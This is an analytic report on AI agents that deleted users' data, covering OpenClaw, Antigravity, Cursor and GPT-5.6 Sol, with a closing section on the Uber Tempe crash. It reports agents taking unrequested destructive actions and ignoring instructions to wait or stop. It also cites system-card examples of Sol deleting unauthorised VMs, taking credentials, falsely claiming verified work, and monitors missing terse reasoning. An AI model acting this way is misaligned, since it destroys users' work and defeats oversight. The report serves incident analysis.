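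*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) assesses the case as an insurer might. It gives the case zero out of three for control, because PocketOS had relied on a written instruction alone to keep the agent from touching production. It finds the failure at two layers: the agent could reach the token, and Railway kept production and its backups where one call could delete both. It adds that an insurer who paid such a claim might try to recover the money from the vendors, but that recovery would depend on the liability caps in the vendors' contracts and on the records they would hand over.

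Railway seems most responsible for how bad the deletion was. It had recognised eight months earlier that volumes needed an undo, it had seen a customer lose production data for lack of one on 13 April, and it needed only days to fix the problem. PocketOS could not have added a delay to Railway's API. Cursor and Anthropic also bear some responsibility, because the agent started the deletion when nobody had asked it to delete anything.

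Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have commented. ABC News asked both companies, Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Anthropic did not answer a request for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company after the recovery. Crane points out that he was using an expensive, highly capable model, which is broadly accurate, although TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that Opus 4.6 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop harmful commands. He does not say whether they were switched on, or whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking him, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the guardrails failed or were never active.

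## Personal agents that deleted an inbox and a disk drive

Lemkin and Crane got their databases back because a hosting company held a copy. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have no such backup. On 27 November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a Greece-based photographer's whole D: drive while clearing one project's cache. Three months later, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had told it to wait for her approval. The photographer could recover little from his drive, but Yue's email was probably recoverable because it was in Gmail.

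### How the instruction to wait got lost

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, in Yue's case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through a messaging app. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old email in some of her accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too. She wanted suggestions about what to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

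A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and on a long job the output of earlier commands fills it up. According to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), the software then summarizes the older conversation, and from then on the model receives that summary in place of the older messages, along with the recent messages in full. This process, called compaction, is on by default, and OpenClaw shows a notice of it only in a verbose display mode, so a user can easily miss it.

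Compaction was a poor fit for Yue's task. Her instruction came before the contents of a very large inbox, so it was among the oldest text and the software would have summarised it early. A summary such as "the user wants old email cleared from several accounts" would describe the work accurately but omit her condition. It would also fit the archiving that the agent was already doing elsewhere, apparently with her permission.

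Yue herself concluded that compaction had removed the instruction. This is plausible, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* notes that other users had complained of losing days of context in the same way. But Yue was not certain that it was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the deletion she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, but told a questioner that she might have missed one. OpenClaw saves each summary in the session's history file, so her file would show whether compaction removed the instruction, but she does not appear to have published it.

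As in the Replit case, the agent's own explanation doesn't help establish what went wrong. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have answered this way even if compaction had removed the original instruction.

### What the test inbox had shown

Yue had been fairly careful. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that she had tried the same workflow for weeks on a separate test inbox, where it worked. She later called the deletion a "rookie mistake" and said those weeks had made her overconfident.

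The test inbox was a poor guide because it was small. Yue gave no size for either inbox, so the numbers here are invented, but the difference they illustrate doesn't depend on them. Suppose the model's window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and each email takes up 400. A test inbox of 50 emails needs 20,000 tokens, a tenth of the window, so the software never has to summarise anything. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs two million tokens, so the software has to summarise about ten times. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost instruction does not return unless the user repeats it or the software has stored it elsewhere.

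A hundred clean runs on the small inbox would therefore have been good evidence that the agent obeys an instruction it can still read. But none of those runs would have triggered compaction, so they would have provided almost no evidence about how the agent behaves on an inbox large enough to trigger it.

The deletion was more the result of misjudging the agent's capability than of a bug. Compaction did roughly what its documentation describes, and Yue trusted the agent with a job she hadn't tested it on. Her expertise may not have helped much, because alignment research mostly concerns how models behave, and the weak point here was the software that controls what text the model receives. A better test would have used an inbox of realistic size and a read-only access token, which was all the access the agent needed to make suggestions.

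OpenClaw also had a stronger form of approval than a sentence in the chat. The project's release notes from the same week, OpenClaw (2026), mention "exec approvals", in which the software checks each command against a list of permitted commands and can ask the user about the rest. This check doesn't depend on the model's input, so it would still work after compaction. The published accounts don't describe Yue's settings, but either she had not set up approvals for these commands or her list already permitted the email tool.

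### Why the stop messages failed

Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. Her screenshot, transcribed on Willison's blog, shows that she sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 PM. She asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands to move email to the trash. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

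Yue wrote afterwards that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Her messages appear in the same conversation as the agent's commands, so the connection was probably not the problem. Their wording is a likelier explanation. OpenClaw compares each incoming message with a fixed list of stop phrases, and if one matches, the software ends the run without using the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made just after the incident, shows that the list had until then contained only the command "/stop" and the single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The whole message had to match one of these, and none of Yue's messages did.

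| Message, sent on its own | Ended a run before the update | Ends a run after it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes |
| Stop! | No | Yes |
| Do not do that | No | Yes |
| Stop don't do anything | No | Yes |
| STOP OPENCLAW | No | Yes |
| Stop deleting my email | No | No |

A message that doesn't match goes to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's current documentation page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* states that by default such a message guides the run at the "next model boundary" (the next time the program calls the model). Other settings hold it until the run has finished. A single command that loops through a mailbox can trash many emails before the model receives the objection, and the model may carry on even after receiving it.

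So the single word "stop", sent from the same phone, might have worked where three more emphatic messages did not. Even that is uncertain, because the documentation says the user must separately ask the agent to kill any background processes it has started. This is awkward in an emergency, since it relies on the agent that the user is trying to stop.

Yue ran to the Mac mini and, in her words, "killed all the processes on the host". This worked because the operating system ended the programs directly, without relying on the phrase list or the model, but it required her to be near the computer. Wang and colleagues classify the case as a failed intervention, in which someone sees the problem and tries to stop it but doesn't regain control.

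### OpenClaw's response

The project expanded its list of stop phrases almost at once. Yue posted on 23 February, and the Openclaw Newsletter lists the longer set under version 2026.2.24. The developers seem to have worked from her screenshot, because the additions include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". Their first version of the change included an automated test that "do not do that" would not stop a run. According to the release notes, that phrase now does stop a run, so all three of her commands work, as do stop words in several other languages.

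The match is still strict, which is why the last row of the table fails. A looser match could misread "don't stop until you've finished", which contains "stop" but means the opposite. But a frightened user is unlikely to remember which phrases count, and a large stop button would be easier to find. OpenClaw's browser interface already had one.

The compaction problem got less attention. OpenClaw's documentation, as of 27 February, describes a default rule that summaries must keep identifiers, such as reference codes, but no similar rule for a user's prohibitions. According to the documentation, OpenClaw can save lasting notes to disk before it summarises. Yue's agent reported that it had written her approval rule into its memory and added, "It won't happen again." A saved note is more durable than a line of old conversation, but like Lemkin's freeze, it is only an instruction that the agent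 may not follow. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had previously acknowledged that the tool was unfinished.

### Whether Yue's email was gone for good

Wang and colleagues write that more than 200 of Yue's emails "had been irreversibly deleted" by the time she ended the process. Çıtak (2026) reported "over 200" the following day in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*. Yue's posts, as Willison, Windows Central and The Daily Star quote them, contain neither that number nor any statement that the loss was permanent. The closest thing to a count is the agent's statement that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails".

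Neither action destroys an email immediately. Archiving in Gmail only removes a message from the inbox. Trashed email stays in the trash for 30 days and can be restored in two clicks, according to Pimentel's *Simple Ways to Recover Deleted or Missing Emails in Gmail* (2025). One of the agent's commands targeted everything older than 15 February, so the deletion presumably happened on or after that date. Yue would then have had about three more weeks to restore her email when she posted. In organisations, an administrator can restore email for a further 25 days after it leaves the trash, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, but a personal account would normally have no administrator.

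The agent could also have emptied the trash. The transcribed screenshot does not show it doing so, but covers only part of the session. Yue does not seem to have said whether she recovered all her emails. On this evidence, "irreversibly" is unsupported and probably wrong. Hua and colleagues write more cautiously that the agent "mistakenly deleted" her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) understates what happened by recording only an attempt to delete them, since both Yue and the agent described completed deletions.

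The email was most likely restorable, in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, though restoring it would have taken some tedious sorting. Another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, fared worse. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that he gave the agent access to his iMessage account and that it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages.

### From one cache folder to a whole drive

The Antigravity user asked The Register to call him Tassos M because he didn't want his name permanently attached to a controversy about Google. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* reproduces part of the interview. Tassos, a photographer and graphic designer, was building a program that would let him rate his pictures and then sort them into folders by rating. According to Windows Central, he needed to restart the app's server, which first meant clearing its cache, a store of temporary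 files that software can normally recreate. He asked the agent to do it.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, `/q` skips the confirmation prompt, and the path at the end identifies the folder. A correct command might have been `rmdir /s /q d:\photoapp\.vite`, where `photoapp` stands for the project and `.vite` for its cache.

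The two commands differ only in the path, but because folders are nested, each piece missing from the end of the path moves the deletion up a level. If `.vite` is missing, the command deletes the whole project. If `photoapp` is missing too, it targets the root of the drive, which contains every other folder. `rmdir /s /q` runs without a confirmation prompt, however large the target is.

It is unclear how the path lost its ending. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes it to a "path parsing error", but this is based on the agent's reading of its own logs. In another message, which Fudzilla quotes, the agent wrote that "the system" had mishandled the command. The model may have written the wrong path, a mistake that could recur in some other form. Or it may have written the right path, and the software that passed it to Windows may have cut it short, which would be an ordinary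 bug that Google could fix for every user. A record of the command as the model wrote it would show which happened.

TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that the agent was running in Turbo mode, which let it execute commands without asking him first. He had never agreed to lose the drive, but his use of this mode complicates the agent's much-quoted statement that he had not given it permission. A permission prompt would have shown him the command with its bare `d:\`. A professional programmer might well have caught the error, but Google also advertises Antigravity to hobbyists, who may not know what the command means. A sandbox that confined deletions to the project folder would have protected both groups.

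### Why the files did not come back

When someone deletes a file in File Explorer, Windows usually moves it to the Recycle Bin, and the user can restore it from there. The `rmdir` command bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without the `/q` option, which only suppresses the confirmation prompt. The agent wrongly attributed the bypass to `/q`, and some of the coverage repeated the mistake.

After such a deletion, Windows treats the space as free. The contents may remain on the disk for a while, and recovery software can search for them, but new files may overwrite them, and many solid-state drives clear freed space on their own. The agent suggested trying such software, but according to the AI Incident Database, Tassos M said that recovery largely failed. Any photographs he also kept on another disk or a memory card would have survived. The loss was irreversible for files that were not recovered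 and had no other copy. No one has shown that Yue's email was irreversibly lost.

Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating, but it does not appear to have published its findings. Another user has since described a similar deletion on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*. The user says Antigravity misread a folder path and ran its cleanup command on the root of the C: drive, which holds Windows, and the computer froze. The user also blames default settings that let the agent run commands without supervision. Parts of the post should be read with caution, such as the reinstallation of the motherboard's firmware, which is stored on a separate chip that a file deletion would not normally affect. If the main claim is accurate, the photographer's case was not an isolated incident, and Google's findings would matter to anyone who lets Antigravity delete files.

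## File deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol after its developer had measured the risk

Deletions like the photographer's happened again in July 2026. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna), of which Sol was the most capable. Within a week, three developers reported that Sol had deleted files or a live database without being asked. OpenAI had published a warning before the deletions and knew from its own tests that Sol exceeded users' instructions more often than the previous model, GPT-5.5.

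### Three reports in one week

Matt Shumer, founder of the AI company OthersideAI, posted on 10 July that Sol had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. During a cleanup, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox` on Shumer's home directory, which holds a user's documents, settings and projects. Like the `rmdir` command that erased the photographer's drive, `rm -rf` deletes a whole folder without confirmation and bypasses the Trash.

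According to the database entry, Shumer stopped the command. But 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, translates a message in which the agent wrote that it had noticed and ended the process itself. In both accounts, most of the files were already gone by then.

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two more cases. The developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered from backups.

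Bruno Lemos, another developer, lost a production database three days after Shumer's post. According to 鹭羽, Lemos wanted a small set of test data for trying his app on his own computer. Sol produced the data, tested the app from end to end, and then began clearing data on its own initiative. A screenshot shows the agent's message that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied the database's tables. Such tests often wipe their database so that every run starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test database. Presumably something on Lemos's computer pointed the tests at the live database. He had made a manual backup an hour earlier, so at worst he lost about an hour of new data.

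The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* mentions two developers who complained of irreversibly deleted files. But Kudish and Lemos both had backups, so of the three developers named here, only Shumer may have lost files permanently. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, contacted him and offered help, according to Ticong. Shumer does not seem to have said how much he recovered.

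All three accounts rest on posts and screenshots. 李 (2026) points out in *大模型安全拉响警报* that a few users' complaints cannot show statistically that the model alone was at fault. OpenAI later confirmed that Sol had deleted users' files, so the general pattern is well established, although nobody has published a full log.

### How a temporary folder became the home directory

HOME is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. It holds the path of the user's home directory, such as `/Users/anna`. When a command contains `$HOME`, the system replaces it with that path. Many programs keep their settings in the home directory, so a developer can test a program without disturbing the real settings by pointing HOME at an empty temporary folder, running the test and then deleting the folder.

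The table gives a simplified reconstruction of how this can go wrong, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the commands from any of the cases.

| Step | Command | What `$HOME` stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Create a temporary folder | `mkdir /tmp/test1` | `/Users/anna` |
| Run the test with HOME changed | `HOME=/tmp/test1 npm test` | `/tmp/test1`, for this command only |
| Delete the temporary folder | `rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/Users/anna` |

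The change to HOME in the second row lasts only until the test ends, so in the third row the command deletes everything in Anna's home directory. Running `rm -rf /tmp/test1` instead would have been safe. In Shumer's case the command contained the full path, so the sub-agent had apparently replaced `$HOME` with the real directory before running it. A filter that searched commands for the text `$HOME` would have missed that command.

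Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, gave the company's explanation in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without a sandbox or auto-review. Auto-review is a second model that checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox and blocks those it rates as unsafe. Without these safeguards, the model tried to redefine HOME as a temporary directory and deleted the user's real home directory by mistake.

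Some retellings make this explanation sound more complete than it was. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* replaces Sottiaux's "most commonly" with "almost always". His wording leaves more room for deletions with some protection switched on. The explanation also can't account for Lemos's database, since emptying its tables did not involve the home directory. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was using full access too, but the other accounts do not mention this.

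Sottiaux called the error an "honest mistake", although nobody had accused the model of erasing files on purpose. The complaint was that it could erase them at all, and that it had started cleaning up without being asked.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who lost about 240 GB says they turned the protections off because Codex could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts, and full access seemed easier. Another user in the thread reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, deleted 700 GB from the computer's main drive when asked to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. If that report is accurate, this kind of error predates Sol.

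### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's tested abilities, faults and safeguards, contains two relevant measurements.

One is a test of accidental data destruction. The model has to complete a task in a folder where the testers have planted the user's changes and data in places where the model might easily overwrite them. For example, a file that the model has to repair might contain the user's half-finished edits. A model that resets the file to its last saved version would destroy those edits and fail, even if its repair was good. OpenAI scored how often each model preserved the user's data, and how often it both did that and completed the task.

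| Model | Spared the data | Spared the data and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI described Sol's first score as "slightly below" that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Those scores mean that Sol destroyed data in 17% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol's failure rate was about two fifths higher. OpenAI did not state the number of tasks, so part of the difference may be chance. It also designed the tasks to provoke the error, so the 17% rate does not predict how often Sol would destroy data in ordinary work.

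Sol destroyed data more often than GPT-5.5. The combined scores are equal only because Sol completed somewhat more of the tasks in which it left the data intact, about 53% compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. For GPT-5.6, it also dropped those instructions and instead trained the model to avoid overwriting, while giving it more autonomy. The test covered only changes inside the folder where the model was working. Shumer and Kudish lost files across their home directories, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence of how the model would behave in cases like theirs.

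The other measurement, a deployment simulation, was closer to real use. OpenAI took records of its own employees' sessions with coding agents, cut each one off partway through, and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue from that point, so that any difference came from the model and not the task. Because real commands would have changed real files, another model simulated the computer's response to each new command, using the code as it was at the time and a record of earlier commands and their results. To check the realism, OpenAI showed Sol a real and a simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, and 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart.

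A monitoring model then rated the severity of misaligned behaviour in each continuation from 0 to 4. Misaligned behaviour here means behaviour that conflicts with what the user wants. Level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not observed in Sol.

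Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol, but stressed that the absolute rates remained low. It attributed the behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its loose reading of instructions, which treats any action as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed, and noticed that standing instructions to keep going could strengthen the effect.

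One of the card's examples is an actual deletion inside OpenAI. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), which the card numbers 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, killed running processes and force-deleted working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that some unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

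In another example, when a job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation. The PocketOS agent had also used a token it happened to find. OpenAI also found that Sol had claimed in a research draft to have computed and verified an equation when it had done neither.

### A low rate across many sessions

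The July card's text describes the rate of level 3 behaviour as low but gives no number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a later simulation in which Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above on 54,218 tasks, or about one flag per 740 tasks. Only some of these flags would concern deletions, and OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', so the rate of deletions among customers remains unknown.

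An example with invented numbers shows how much a low rate can add up to. Suppose that one session in 100,000 ends with the agent destroying files that the user wanted to keep, and that customers run two million sessions a day:

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 losses a day, or about 600 a month.

If a quarter of those users have no backup, 150 people a month permanently lose their files. Yet a user who runs 1,000 sessions a year has only about a 1% chance of losing files in that year, a risk many would accept in return for the help.

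Averages can also mislead if the danger is concentrated in one setting. Suppose all the losses happen in the 5% of sessions with full access and no sandbox. The rate in those sessions is then one in 5,000, and a user who always works this way has about an 18% chance of a loss over 1,000 sessions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that such deletions happen "extremely rarely". He could be right while the people who had chosen full access faced a substantial risk.

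His "handful of reports" doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only the reports OpenAI had investigated, and a person who restores a few lost files from a backup may never tell the company.

### Whether the warning protected users

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it looked for the fault and published what it found, including embarrassing examples. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, already included the warning when only a small group of partners had access to the models. The July card advised users to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. Codex also had a sandbox and auto-review, and Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode. Replit and Google published much less about their agents' failures.

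Critics reply that OpenAI had identified the problem and should have dealt with it before release. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, argues that OpenAI classified the failure, measured it against the previous model and "shipped anyway". 鹭羽 makes a similar complaint.

The first page of the July card does warn that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent. But the sentence is in an item that begins with cybersecurity, and it refers only to actions the user had not asked for. The explicit reference to deleting important data and the advice to supervise are both on page 18. Neither passage advises Codex users to keep the sandbox on, the most useful precaution they could have taken. To benefit from the card, a customer had to find these passages, work out that they applied to files on a home computer and then change a setting in a different product.

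Supervision was also weak protection against this error, because `rm -rf` deletes files as fast as the computer can process them. Shumer's case shows that stopping it partway can still be too late.

Sottiaux's own proposed remedies support the critics. According to Slashdot, he wrote that OpenAI did not want this behaviour even in full-access mode. He promised to update the developer message (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model), guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the software around the model. Based on its own results, OpenAI could at least have guided more users towards safer modes before 9 July. The promised update to the developer message looks like a partial return to the cautionary instructions OpenAI had dropped. It is less clear that OpenAI could have foreseen the HOME error itself, since neither of its published tests covered it.

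The disclosure probably did more good after the deletions than before them. It let reporters and customers connect three scattered complaints with a tendency OpenAI had measured, which made it hard for OpenAI to dismiss them as user error. A warning on the screen where users turn on full access would have reached more of the people at risk.

### The repair and the GPT-6 results

Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem within days. OpenAI does not appear to have published one as a separate document, though he said more about the cause in August. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports his explanation that the agent had reused variables such as HOME for temporary cleanup commands, which then ran on the user's real folders. On 20 August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had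 patched the fault and that deletion commands now check their target before running. Both accounts are second-hand. Such a check should catch a command like the one on Shumer's Mac, because it depends on which folder would be deleted, however the command refers to it.

The model stayed in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from 6 August, introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT but says Codex users still had the July versions. The card's table of contents lists no test of destructive actions.

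GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Its system card does not appear to include a score on the overwriting test to compare with Sol's 0.83. It does include a test in simulated workplace software, such as email, web browsing and project management, with ambiguous instructions and other traps. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. But when the models also received OpenAI's default confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, Sol's rate fell to 0.0% as well. The test therefore probably doesn't cover the kind of work in which Sol deleted people's files.

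The deployment simulation is more informative. On the same 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, 53% fewer. A cheaper successor, GPT-6 Sol, received 42 flags on a slightly smaller set of tasks, compared with 66 for the older Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better because of the test. When OpenAI excluded the sessions in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

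Another weakness of the comparison, which is harder to remove, is that OpenAI's monitor judges a model by its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In separate tests, Sol described planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 had. Astra's reasoning was often shorter than Sol's, and on tasks involving destructive actions it gave the monitor less information even when it was about as long. Some of Astra's improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Astra also did better in tests that scored its actions.

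OpenAI now also monitors most of Astra's use of outside tools when it works for customers, and in many cases can pause a conversation automatically. It concedes that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes, a serious limit when a single command can empty a home directory. Complaints have continued with the newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports that GPT-6 Sol wrecked a server it had been told to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. So far this is only one customer's account.

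## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system, fitted it to a Volvo XC90 and put the car on public roads, so Uber was both developer and operator. The car was experimental, but it counts as a deployed system because it was driving among the public. Unlike the coding agents described so far, it had a person paid to watch it and step in. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat, and Uber relied on her to brake in emergencies that its software would not handle.

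The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data, video of Vasquez and her phone records, so it is much firmer evidence than the posts and screenshots that document the file deletions. Uber supplied most of the data, but the investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. Some press figures differ slightly because they come from the preliminary findings. For example, KJZZ (2018) reports that the system detected Herzberg six seconds before impact and recognised the emergency at 1.3 seconds, while the final figures are 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

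### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software sorted each object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"). It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

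According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software dropped an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated a newly reclassified object as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left the whole time.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
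|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

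Keeping the tracking history would not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had held long enough to give the software some history, but the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane, not across it. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that path was no longer clear.

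The software had now detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second, which the company called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the supervisor time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her that it had begun. After that second, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

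Vasquez looked up about a second before impact. The alert came with 0.2 seconds left, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

### How much room the car had

When the car first detected Herzberg, it was 350 feet from her, according to the NTSB, and needed about 71 feet to brake to a stop. Braking distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The car was doing 44.3 mph, or 65 feet per second, and Tempe police calculated that it could brake on that road at 0.92 g (0.92 times the acceleration of gravity), or 29.6 feet per second squared. This gives 65² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 71 feet. The NTSB's figure of 350 feet roughly matches the 364 feet the car would cover in 5.6 seconds at 65 feet per second.

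Uber did not let the software brake that hard. The company capped deceleration at 0.71 g and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so a car travelling at a steady speed needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. The table compares the two kinds of braking. The first two distances are the NTSB's, and the other figures are calculated from the recorded speeds and leave out reaction time.

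| Moment | Distance left | Needed with the hardest braking | Needed within Uber's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds: first detection | 350 ft | 71 ft | 136 ft |
| 3.9 seconds: the car leaves a curve | 243 ft | 73 ft | 138 ft |
| 2.6 seconds: first classified as a bicycle | about 160 ft | 72 ft | 137 ft |
| 1.2 seconds: emergency recognised | about 73 ft | 68 ft | 130 ft |

If the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly, it could have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped the car within its own braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, only maximum braking with no delay would have been enough.

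Braking at 0.71 g starting 1.2 seconds before the crash would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph if the brakes had applied full force immediately. With the limit on how quickly braking force could build up, the car would still have been going between 31 and 35 mph, so removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the harm, and made the build-up limit four times higher. By the same calculation, those changes together would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

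Slowing down might have been enough to avoid the crash. Herzberg was crossing at roughly five feet per second, judging by the lane widths, so a car that arrived a second later might have passed behind her. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept the tracking history and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. The software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. The result is weak evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians, because Uber was testing its own fix against a crash that its engineers already knew in detail.

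### A system that worked as designed

The driving system logged no sensor or software failure on the trip, and the investigators found no bug that explains the crash. The shifting classifications were a performance limit of the kind ISO 21448 covers, and Uber's design choices caused that limit to result in a collision.

The most basic choice was to leave out people who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's automation report states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The investigators' explanation is slightly inconsistent, though both versions mean the software was unprepared for an ordinary event. They write that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, but also that it could identify pedestrians elsewhere and merely did not expect them to cross.

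Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. It trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones. At the crash site, the central reservation had an ornamental brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs beside it prohibited crossing. The city later counted 66 pedestrians there in one day, though a nearby concert probably inflated the number.

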